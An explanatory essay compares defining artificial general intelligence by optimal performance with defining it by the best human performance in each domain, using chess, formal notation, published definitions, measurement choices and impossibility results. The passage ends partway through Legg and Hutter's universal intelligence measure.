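# Defining artificial general intelligence by optimal performance or by the best human performance

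## The two definitions and how they are related

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that is competent across a wide range of domains. A domain is a class of tasks on which performance can be scored, such as chess, medical diagnosis or proving theorems. Researchers disagree about how competent the system has to be. Some use the optimal definition, which requires the best possible score in every domain. Others use the best-human definition, which requires the system to score at least as well in every domain as the best human in that domain. A proof that AGI is impossible, or a claim that it has arrived, can be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

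### Three standards in chess

Chess shows the gap between the definitions because it has both a rating scale and, for some positions, a record of perfect play. The difference between two players' ratings on this scale, called Elo, predicts the share of points each will take from a match, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the highest-rated human, at 2804.

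Programs play at a higher level. The researchers behind *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) deliberately held back the program Leela Chess Zero, limiting it to 1,500 nodes (roughly, positions examined) per search so that they could run more games. They still put its strength at about 3050. The Elo formula converts a lead of 246 points into an expected score per game:

1 / (1 + 10^(−246/400)) ≈ 0.80

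So the weakened program should take about 80% of the points against Carlsen. This figure is rough because the researchers inferred Leela's rating from its results against another program, whose rating on the human scale was an estimate. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Carlsen is good at chess only "with respect to human performance levels", because programs play better than he does.

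A program can beat every human and still not play perfectly. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that in any chess position, either White wins with best play, or Black does, or the game is a draw. A perfect player never makes a move that gives away the result the position allows. Strong programs do make such moves, and a 2017 match proves it whatever the correct result from the starting position is. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports 100 games between DeepMind's AlphaZero and Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. AlphaZero won 25 games with White and 3 with Black, and drew the other 72. If the starting position is a draw, Stockfish made a mistake of this kind in all 28 of its losses. If White wins with best play, it did so in the 3 games it lost with White, and if Black wins,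 in the 25 it lost with Black.

A single position can show the same thing. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela failed to find the forced checkmate in a composed puzzle after searching 60 million positions. Leela spent 92.5% of the search on a different first move, because the winning line begins by giving up material and looks bad until the search has found the whole mating sequence.

Perfect play in chess is known for positions with few pieces. Tablebases are files that store the true result of every position up to a given number of pieces, so a program that looks up its moves in them cannot err. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced on the chess site Lichess that the free tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to count Leela's wrong moves in endings with three and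 four pieces. Perfect play from the first move is also a well-defined standard, but no one can yet check a whole game against it because no such record exists for the full game.

In chess, the best-human definition requires a machine to reach Magnus Carlsen's level, which programs passed long ago. The optimal definition requires perfect play, which no program is known to achieve over the whole game.

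### The definitions in symbols

Three quantities are enough to state both definitions exactly:

- p(A,d) is the expected score of system A in domain d, meaning its average over many attempts, so that luck on a single attempt does not count.
- h(d) is the expected score of the best human in domain d.
- o(d) is the best possible expected score in domain d, the highest that any way of doing the tasks would earn.

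System A meets the optimal definition if p(A,d) = o(d) for every domain d. It meets the best-human definition if p(A,d) ≥ h(d) for every domain d. Matching the best human is therefore enough, though some authors require a strictly higher score.

The values of h are records, and no single person holds them all. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that few people are equally good at everything, giving the example of someone who is better at chess than at tennis. A machine that meets the best-human definition has to match all these records, including the chess champion's at chess and the leading diagnostician's at diagnosis.

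The best possible score in a domain, o(d), can be below 100%. For example, if some written records fit two diseases equally well, a diagnostician who has only those records will sometimes pick the wrong disease, even with flawless reasoning. A system that makes mistakes is still optimal if no system could make fewer with the same information.

The two definitions also differ in domains where humans can do little. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals perform at a level no human reaches. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further by including in an AGI's range every capability that a system could efficiently learn, even those that no human could, and by that measure humans are not general intelligences. Where h(d), the best human score, is zero, every system meets the best-human definition in that domain, while the optimal definition still requires the maximum. Adding domains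 far outside human ability therefore makes the optimal definition harder to satisfy and leaves the best-human definition almost unchanged.

### Why the relation runs one way

No human can score above the best possible, so h(d) ≤ o(d) in every domain. If a system reaches o(d) everywhere, it also reaches at least h(d) everywhere:

p(A,d) = o(d) ≥ h(d) for every d

Any system that met the optimal definition would therefore also meet the best-human definition, so a proof that no system can meet the best-human definition also proves that no system can meet the optimal one.

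The reverse does not hold. Showing that every system falls below o(d) in at least one domain is enough to refute the optimal definition, but a system can fall below o(d) and still be above h(d), as Stockfish was in chess. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, illustrate this across three domains.

| Domain | Best human, h | Best possible, o | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
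| Chess endings with up to seven pieces | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis from written records | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Proving theorems from a fixed list | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

System A meets the best-human definition because it beats the best human in the first two domains and ties in the third. It fails the optimal definition because it scores below the optimum in all three. System B is optimal in two domains but fails both definitions because it scores 0.02 below the best human at proving theorems. Its average of 0.84 is higher than System A's 0.83, but both definitions require a system to meet the standard in every domain. No system can meet the optimal definition and fail the best-human one, because it would need a score equal to o(d) and below h(d) in some domain, and o(d) is never below h(d).

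The size of a proven shortfall matters too. Suppose someone proves that every machine must score at least 0.03 below the best possible in diagnosis. Machines could then score at most 0.91, which is below the optimal 0.94 but above the best human's 0.88. A proven shortfall of 0.07 would cap machines at 0.87, so they could meet neither definition. In general, a proof that machines fall short of o(d) by some amount also rules out meeting the best-human definition when that amount is larger than o(d) − h(d), the gap between the optimum and the best human. If the best human is already optimal, the gap is zero and any shortfall is enough. Showing that machines cannot meet the best-human definition therefore takes more than a proof that they cannot meet the optimal one. It also requires an argument about how close humans come to the optimum in that domain.

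This assumes that both definitions cover the same domains and score them in the same way. A proof that no machine can match the best human novelist would not show that optimal performance is impossible under a definition that covers only board games. Published definitions differ in the domains they cover and in several other respects besides the standard of performance, so a reader has to check that two definitions otherwise match before applying the rule.

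### Where the term came from

The people who brought the term into use were comparing machines with humans. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, contains the earliest known use. The paper is about how new technology might destabilise relations between armed states. By advanced AGI, Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. He did not specify whose brain the systems had to rival. He was concerned with machines replacing people, and a machine could replace most workers without matching the best of them.

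In December of the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) did use the best humans as a benchmark, but for superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This is stricter than the best-human definition because it requires a wide margin, but looser because it allows exceptions. It still compares the intellect with people, so a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could fall well short of optimal.

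The term spread through a book title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on systems with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM gives 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the name appealed to computer scientists frustrated by what they saw as the narrowness of their field. Goertzel himself thinks "general" is a flawed word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at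 others, and he did not take the name to mean the best possible result on every problem.

The optimal standard comes from mathematical theory. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a survey of the field, discusses definitions tied to human-level performance alongside AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI weighs possible explanations of what it has observed, gives more weight to those that a short computer program can express, and chooses the best actions given the resulting predictions. Legg also contributed to this theory when he and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, a measure that does not refer to human performance.

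Comparisons with people have remained common. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of definitions in which the human standard varies considerably. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defined human-level AI by the average human and used a separate label, AI+, for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar reserved "AGI" for a system that performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", which is the best-human definition with the added requirement that the system exceed the best humans, not just match them.

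### What turns on the difference

An argument against one definition can be mistaken for an argument against the other, as a public dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis shows. In December 2025 LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". He argued that human intelligence is specialised and that people are terrible at chess. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* reports that Hassabis conceded that Magnus Carlsen, with finite memory and limited time for each move, may not be strictly optimal. LeCun's chess example shows that the best human performance, h(d), is below optimal performance, o(d), so humans fail the optimal definition. It is not evidence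 that machines cannot reach h(d), which they have already done in chess.

In a later paper, LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues separate the two kinds of definition more carefully. They reject as infeasible any definition that covers everything computable, partly because a system with finite energy cannot spread it over infinitely many tasks. They object to most human-level definitions because they think human ability is too narrow to be called "general". This objection is to the name, and it would still apply if a machine matched the best human in every domain. They do call one human-level definition infeasible, again because resources are finite. That definition requires direct performance at or above human level over a wide range of tasks. But people with finite brains set all the human scores, so the argument needs a further step to show that a single machine could not reach them all. They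 propose instead the goal of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which suggests that they do not regard human scores as a limit on machines.

Other impossibility arguments define AGI by human performance. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) presents a "no-go theorem" about a superhuman AGI that must outperform a human player in some games and never be outperformed by that player in any. The definition also includes a condition that depends on the judgement of human experts. If we set that condition aside and suppose that the human is the best player of each game, a sound proof that no such system can exist would also rule out an optimal system, which would never do worse than the human and would do better wherever the human left room for improvement. However, some published proofs switch standards partway through,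 so readers need to check that a proof uses the same standard as its definition.

Legg has said that "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028, and Scientific American reports that prominent computer scientists think large language models have already achieved AGI. A theorem that no machine can be optimal in every domain contradicts neither view. If Legg's forecast came true, it would not show that any machine had matched the best human in every domain, because a system can handle many tasks competently and still perform worse than the leading specialist in each.

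## Choices that fix what a definition of AGI demands

The optimal and best-human definitions each set a standard of performance, but neither is complete until someone chooses the tasks, the people, the tools and the time allowed. Depending on these choices, the same system can meet one researcher's standard for "human-level" and fail another's.

### Five published definitions

Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure gives each system a score without reference to human performance, and it has no pass mark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the score as "expected performance across the space of all computable tasks", roughly the tasks that some computer program could carry out.

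OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He saw skill as only the product of intelligence. A system with enough built-in knowledge or practice can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still cope badly with new ones.

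Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) replaced the single threshold with a scale in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". An Emerging system is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one "outperforms 100% of humans". A system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to earn that level as a general system.

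Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) returned to a single threshold in *A Definition of AGI*. They count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

| Definition | Human standard | Match or exceed | Domains | Doing or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | None | No pass mark | All computable tasks | Achieving goals |
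| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", not specified further | Exceed | Most economically valuable work | Doing |
| Chollet | Humans with similar prior knowledge | No pass mark | A stated scope of tasks | Learning |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Median skilled adult | Match | Most cognitive tasks | Both |
| Morris and colleagues, Superhuman level | Every human | Exceed | Most cognitive tasks | Both |
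| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Match | Ten cognitive domains | Mostly doing, with some tests of learning |
| Best-human definition | Best human in each domain | Match | Every domain on a stated list | Depends on the list |

### Which human

The median adult is the easiest standard to measure, and few people would deny that the median adult has general intelligence. In specialist work, though, this standard requires almost no skill, because the median adult cannot, for example, remove an appendix. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as adults who are literate and fluent in English when the task is writing in English. This makes the standard considerably higher. If 5% of adults have a skill, the 90th percentile among them is the top 0.5% of all adults.

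A professional standard suits questions about employment, because an employer compares the machine with the person who would otherwise do the job. OpenAI's wording seems to imply this standard but leaves unclear whether the machine must beat the typical worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues read it as closest to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile.

Even "well-educated adult" can be interpreted in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything they test, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would not meet that standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, still gives definitions of this type a high mark for precisely specifying the human comparison group.

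The best living human is the natural standard for asking whether machines could take over the most advanced work in a field, which only a few people can do. A standard based on the best human ever cannot fall when a champion retires, but no one can retest the dead, who often worked under different rules and with different equipment.

Extremes are also hard to measure. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then locating the AI system within the distribution of their scores. They consider requiring a system to match the highest score in the sample, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The sample's top scorer is unlikely to be the world's best, since a random sample of 1,000 people from a population of five billion adults has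 a one in five million chance of including the best performer.

### Why "best" must mean best expected score

Suppose 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1023/1024)^1000 ≈ 0.62

The top score in the group will average about 9.6, but the winner has no skill and should expect five correct guesses on the next ten flips, like everyone else.

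If h(d), the score of the best human, meant the highest score anyone had ever obtained, a machine would need to guess nine or ten flips correctly on average. No machine could do so, and a reader might wrongly conclude that humans have an ability machines lack. h(d) should instead be the highest expected score of any person, which is 5. That is also the best possible expected score, so a machine that guesses at random meets both definitions in this domain.

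Real records reflect both skill and luck, and luck makes up a larger share of the top score as more people are tested. Testers can remove much of this bias by using one set of tasks to find the best person and a new set to score that person.

For some tasks, one success is enough, even a lucky one. A theorem needs only one proof, so a mathematician might reasonably care about the best result anyone obtains. A fair comparison would then allow the machine as many attempts as all the humans made in total, which amounts to comparing it with a team of humans.

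### One person, the domain-by-domain best, or a team

Suppose Ana scores 0.9 at chess and 0.3 at diagnosis, Ben scores 0.3 and 0.9, and Carla scores 0.6 at both. A machine that scores 0.7 at both does better than Carla in each domain, so it has matched one whole person. It still does worse than Ana at chess and worse than Ben at diagnosis. The best human score in each domain is 0.9, and none of the three people achieves that in both.

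"At least as good as some human at everything" is therefore a far weaker requirement than "no human is better at anything". The stronger wording sounds like a comparison with individuals, but it is equivalent to matching the best human in each domain. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this stronger standard, saying that theirs is "not a superhuman aggregate" of what educated people know and can do. An argument for the stronger standard is that a society sends chess problems to Ana and patients to Ben, so a machine that is to replace both has to match Ana at chess and Ben at medicine.

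Comparing a machine with teams raises the standard again, and it is the only sensible comparison for some work, such as designing an airliner, that no individual does alone. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who wrote *Human ≠ AGI*, thinks that a system combining the AI abilities of 2020 would on average outperform any person across all possible problems, but "perhaps not humanity as a whole". The best-human definition as stated here compares a machine with individuals. A version that used teams would have to specify their size, since a thousand people with a year can do things that ten people cannot.

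### Tools, and matching or exceeding

Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools, including AI tools, when they set the human score, but suggest that the answer depends on the task. For example, anyone judging the safety of a self-driving car would want to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the real alternative. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving human participants the same tools as the AI system, and point out that a test of memory for historical events stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet.

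Whether people may use the system being tested can decide the result before anyone runs the test. If they may, and time and cost do not count, they can copy the system's answers, so their best score can never be lower than the system's. A definition that requires a machine to beat humans therefore has to bar them from using that machine.

No machine can exceed humans in every domain if a definition's list includes even one ceiling, meaning a domain in which nothing can do better than the best human already does. Noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent is a ceiling, because the best possible result is a draw and plenty of people can manage one. Machines may still match humans in every domain on such a list. Requiring them to exceed humans has some appeal, though, since an employer has little reason to switch to a machine that only matches a person unless the machine is cheaper.

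### Which domains, and how many of them

Most of the definitions above leave out physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. Morris and colleagues say physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite, though they allow that some cognitive tasks might require knowledge that only a body can provide. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed five tests that include cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen, which would require a robot. OpenAI's "economically valuable work" would seem to cover plumbing and nursing, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

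Researchers can measure economic value, but it can miss abilities such as artistic creativity that have no clear price. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that defining AGI by economic value reduces scientific and social questions about the goals of AI to economic ones.

A definition must also specify how many of its domains a system has to succeed in. Morris and colleagues require success on "most" tasks. They expect the eventual threshold to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead grades generality in levels, one of which is for systems that operate successfully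 across the majority of human cognitive domains.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores. They took their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results, and gave each domain a weight of 10%. Each one covers several narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, includes recalling a story and retaining a user's corrections. The paper describes tasks and leaves evaluators to judge whether a system can do them, so two evaluators may arrive at different totals. These are its scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

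| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

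Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so a system must succeed in every domain to qualify. Below 100%, the total can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. A geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores instead of adding them, would reveal such gaps. It gives GPT-5 an overall score of zero because GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) pursues this idea by varying an exponent in the formula that combines the scores, on the view that general intelligence means being good enough in every domain.

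### Learning, time, cost and date

Suppose one system scores 0.90 at a new board game after ten million practice games, and another scores 0.80 after a hundred. The first plays better, but Chollet would probably call the second more intelligent if both started with similar knowledge. A standard based on present skill shows users what they will get today, and testers can check it directly. A standard based on learning is better suited to a world where new tasks keep appearing. Morris and colleagues include the ability to learn new skills because developers cannot prepare a system for every use in advance. A definition that tests learning must also fix the amount of practice, because the best humans have usually trained for years.

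The time allowed can determine whether a machine matches the best human. Imagine that the best human proves 60% of a list of theorems when given a week for each, while a machine proves 58% with an hour for each and 65% with a week. The machine matches the human only if it also gets a week. Speed also affects usefulness. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Cost matters too, because a machine that equals the best mathematician at a billion dollars per proof would be too expensive to replace anyone. Under the optimal definition, these limits change the target, since the best chess that any program could play in one second on a given computer may fall short of perfect play.

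A definition based on the human record also needs to specify the record's date. Suppose the best human at proving theorems scores 0.60 in 2026 and a machine scores 0.61. If someone reaches 0.63 in 2030, the unchanged machine no longer meets a definition that uses the current record. If the standard is the best living human, an unchanged machine can become an AGI when a champion dies. Fixing the record at a stated date prevents both problems. However, a fixed record eventually reflects the performance of people who had less to learn from than their successors. Chess players, for example, now train with programs.

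### How high the human standard should be

Critics of demanding definitions object that most people would fail them. A machine that had to do everything any human can do would need the abilities of many geniuses. Calling this standard "human-level" makes AGI look distant, because current systems fall short of a level that no human reaches. They argue that a definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person.

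Opponents reply that a standard most people meet is too weak to matter for risk. Warnings about AGI have mostly concerned systems that could outwit people or transform science, and the average person does neither. Morris and colleagues, who divide AGI into levels, partly support this view. They expect economic disruption at the Expert level but place many of the most extreme dangers at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. But they also think Competent AGI, which matches only the median skilled adult, could bring rapid social change.

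Even a definition of AGI that demands only average performance in every domain excludes most people. If people's abilities in ten domains were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but it is still below half.

Neither camp gives a good reason to use the same threshold to define general intelligence and to warn of danger. Yampolskiy observes that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it outperforms humans in a few strategic domains. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise give separate names to systems that could engineer a pandemic or run AI research unaided, and say that some of these could arrive before AGI. A low standard can therefore be a reasonable definition of general intelligence but a poor warning of danger. The first camp's complaint applies to the best-human definition only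 if its users present it as a description of ordinary human ability.

### Whether humans are general

Yampolskiy rejects human performance as a measure of generality. In *Human ≠ AGI* he calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general if some other agent can learn even one task that no human can.

He offers several candidates. Existing programs can estimate a person's age and smoking status from an image of the retina, or recover passwords from the sound of typing. He also borrows a thought experiment from LeCun, in which a device rearranges the roughly one million nerve fibres leaving one eye into a fixed random order. LeCun is confident that even an infant's brain would never learn to see as well through the scrambled nerve as through a normal one. In an example from Chollet, people are good at finding a short route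 through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. Yampolskiy suggests showing that a task is impossible for humans to learn, rather than merely hard, by estimating how fast a person could learn it and checking whether 120 years would be enough.

Some of these examples are weak support for the argument. People who do badly at the longest-route problem might improve with training, and few people have ever practised reading age from a retina. The lifetime test is more convincing because it sets a definite limit. Still, there is very likely at least one task that a machine could learn and no human could, and under Yampolskiy's definition one such task is enough for the argument to hold.

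The conclusion has little bearing on whether a machine can match the best human. Yampolskiy accepts that an AGI restricted to human domains and human levels of expertise would be the same as human-level AI. He otherwise keeps human-level AI separate from AGI, which he equates with superintelligence. Someone who adopts his terms would have to rename the best-human definition but not change the scores it requires.

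### What a definition must specify

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, raises a more basic objection, that "human-level intelligence" has no fixed meaning. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way of combining scores. Majumdar adds that humans are not general, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic. This second objection is weaker, because human performance can be a useful standard even if humans are not general.

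Majumdar treats AGI as a relation, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). Here A is the system, T the set of tasks, μ the probability distribution over those tasks, Π the measure of performance, and B the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use. Majumdar argues that the statement "A is AGI" is undefined unless T, μ, Π and B are specified. In the supporting theorem, a system that does well on one task and badly on another passes if all the probability is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second.

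Suppose a machine diagnoses 94% of common diseases correctly and 60% of rare ones, while the best doctor diagnoses 92% and 70%. If 90% of the cases are common, the machine is more accurate overall, at 90.6% to the doctor's 89.8%. If half are common, the doctor is more accurate, at 81% to the machine's 77%. The claim that the machine is "as good as the best human at diagnosis" is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses the mix of cases or counts common and rare diseases as separate domains.

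Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy a system's status as AGI. The proof does not establish this, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system currently fails on none of those it is likely to meet. Moving 1% of the probability to a task it cannot do raises its failure rate to 1%, so it still qualifies as AGI. Moving 6% disqualifies it. A tiny change is enough only when the system's failure rate is already close to the limit.

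Definitions that require success in every domain need no weights between domains, but they still need a stated distribution of tasks within each one. Majumdar avoids such worst-case standards because adding one very hard task can ruin any system's result. That is a fair objection to a fixed pass mark. Under the best-human definition, the pass mark varies with the task, so adding a task that no human can do does not affect whether a system passes.

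Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely. Such a limit applies to a procedure that must judge every possible system correctly, so testers can still estimate how one system performs from a sample of tasks, with a margin of error.

To answer Majumdar, then, a best-human definition has to specify:

- the domains, and how testers draw the tasks in each
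- the scoring rule, with expected scores and not single results
- the people whose record counts, whether they work alone, and the date of the record
- the practice, tools, time and money allowed to each side
- whether the machine must match or exceed the record, and in how many domains

For diagnosis, such a definition might require that, on cases drawn at random from the past year's admissions at ten named hospitals, the system's expected share of correct diagnoses be at least that of the best individual doctor as of 1 January 2026. Both would work from the written record with the same reference books, no AI assistance and an hour per case, and the system would have to cost no more per case than the doctor. Critics could still dispute the standard, by calling the hospitals unrepresentative or the hour too short, but whether a given system meets it would be a question of fact.

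## Testing the demand for optimal performance in every domain

The optimal definition needs one more choice than the best-human definition, because "the best possible score" can mean at least three things:

- **Optimal everywhere:** the system gets the highest possible score in every single environment.
- **Optimal on average:** the system gets the highest possible average over all environments, under stated weights.
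- **Optimal for its machine:** the system runs the best program that a given computer can run with its time and memory.

An environment is whatever a system acts on. It takes in the system's actions and returns observations and numerical rewards that measure how well the system is doing. A chess game against a particular opponent is one environment, so a domain such as chess contains many environments. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

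### Optimal everywhere

Two simple environments are enough to show that no system can perform optimally in every domain. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes a system whose first action determines all its later rewards. In one environment, going left brings a reward of 1 at every step and going right brings 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The system has no information about which environment it is in before it moves.

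A policy that goes left with probability q has an expected reward per step of q in the first environment and 1 − q in the second. The best possible reward in each is 1, which requires q = 1 in the first and q = 0 in the second, so no policy can be optimal in both. The two rewards always add up to 1, so any gain in one environment is an equal loss in the other. Neither a system with more computing power nor a person could do better, because the choice comes before any evidence and is irreversible.

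The result depends on treating the two environments as separate domains. If testers treat them as one domain and pick between them by tossing a coin, the best possible expected score is 0.5, and every policy achieves it. A single policy could also score 1 in both environments if the system learned in time which one it was in, for example from a signpost at the start. The argument therefore does not apply to a definition that requires optimal performance only in chess and diagnosis, since a system can tell a chessboard from a medical record, but it does apply to one that covers every computable environment.

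A weaker demand is that a system become optimal eventually, after it has had time to learn. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that no policy can make the gap between its future reward and the best still achievable shrink to zero in every computable environment. A policy called BayesExp can make the average gap over time shrink to zero, but only by exploring so much that it takes actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A system that has entered an inescapable trap also has no gap, because nothing it could do from there would earn more reward.

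Another weaker standard is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this standard when the environments include all computable ones. If a rival ever does better than a policy, the two must act differently at some point. One can then construct an environment that leads to that point, then gives a reward of 1 for ever to a system that follows the original policy and 0 to any other, so the rival does worse there. Even a system that resigns every chess game on the first move is Pareto optimal, so the standard cannot identify intelligent systems. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) calls AIXI, the ideal agent introduced earlier, optimal because no other agent performs better in all possible environments,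 but this is equally true of a system that acts at random.

### Problems that no program can solve, or solve in time

Some tasks have correct answers that no program can always give. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose a program H always gave the correct answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program's text as input and uses H to check whether that program finishes when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H's answer is "finishes", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

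Every program therefore falls short of a perfect score on the halting problem, but programs can come arbitrarily close. Suppose testers number the questions and ask the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. A program that stores the right answers to the first ten questions is correct at least 99.9% of the time, and one with a longer table does better still. Such programs exist even if nobody knows which answers to store. So some program can match the best human unless that human is perfect at the halting problem.

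Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no program answers every case correctly. Undecidable problems also occur outside logic. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites earlier proofs that planning is undecidable in a standard model of environments that the agent can only partly observe.

Other problems are computable, but perfect answers take too long. Chess on the ordinary board is a finite game, so a large enough table could record perfect play. To study how the difficulty grows, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) generalised the game to boards of n by n squares. *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes a game in which each side has one king, the numbers of its other pieces grow with the board, and the task is to decide who can force checkmate from any given position. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that this task is EXPTIME-complete, which means that a program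 can solve it in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so generalised chess does too in the worst case.

The proof starts from a game already known to be this hard. Two players take turns changing one true-or-false variable, and logical formulas determine who loses. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) explains that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein represented each variable by a small group of chess pieces. White can force a win in the resulting chess position exactly when the first player can force a win in the original game.

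Suppose exponential growth only doubled the work with each extra row and column, starting from two steps on a board of one square. A 100 by 100 board would take 2^100 steps, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years. Exhaustive search eventually finds the right move, so generalised chess is an obstacle to the optimal definition only if there is a time limit. In that case, perfect play on large boards is beyond any practical machine, though many individual positions may still be easy.

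### Optimal on average: Legg and Hutter's measure

A system that cannot be best in every environment might still have the best average. The best-known attempt to define such an average comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent's policy, and Υ(π) is its overall score.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
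- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent should expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, known as the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

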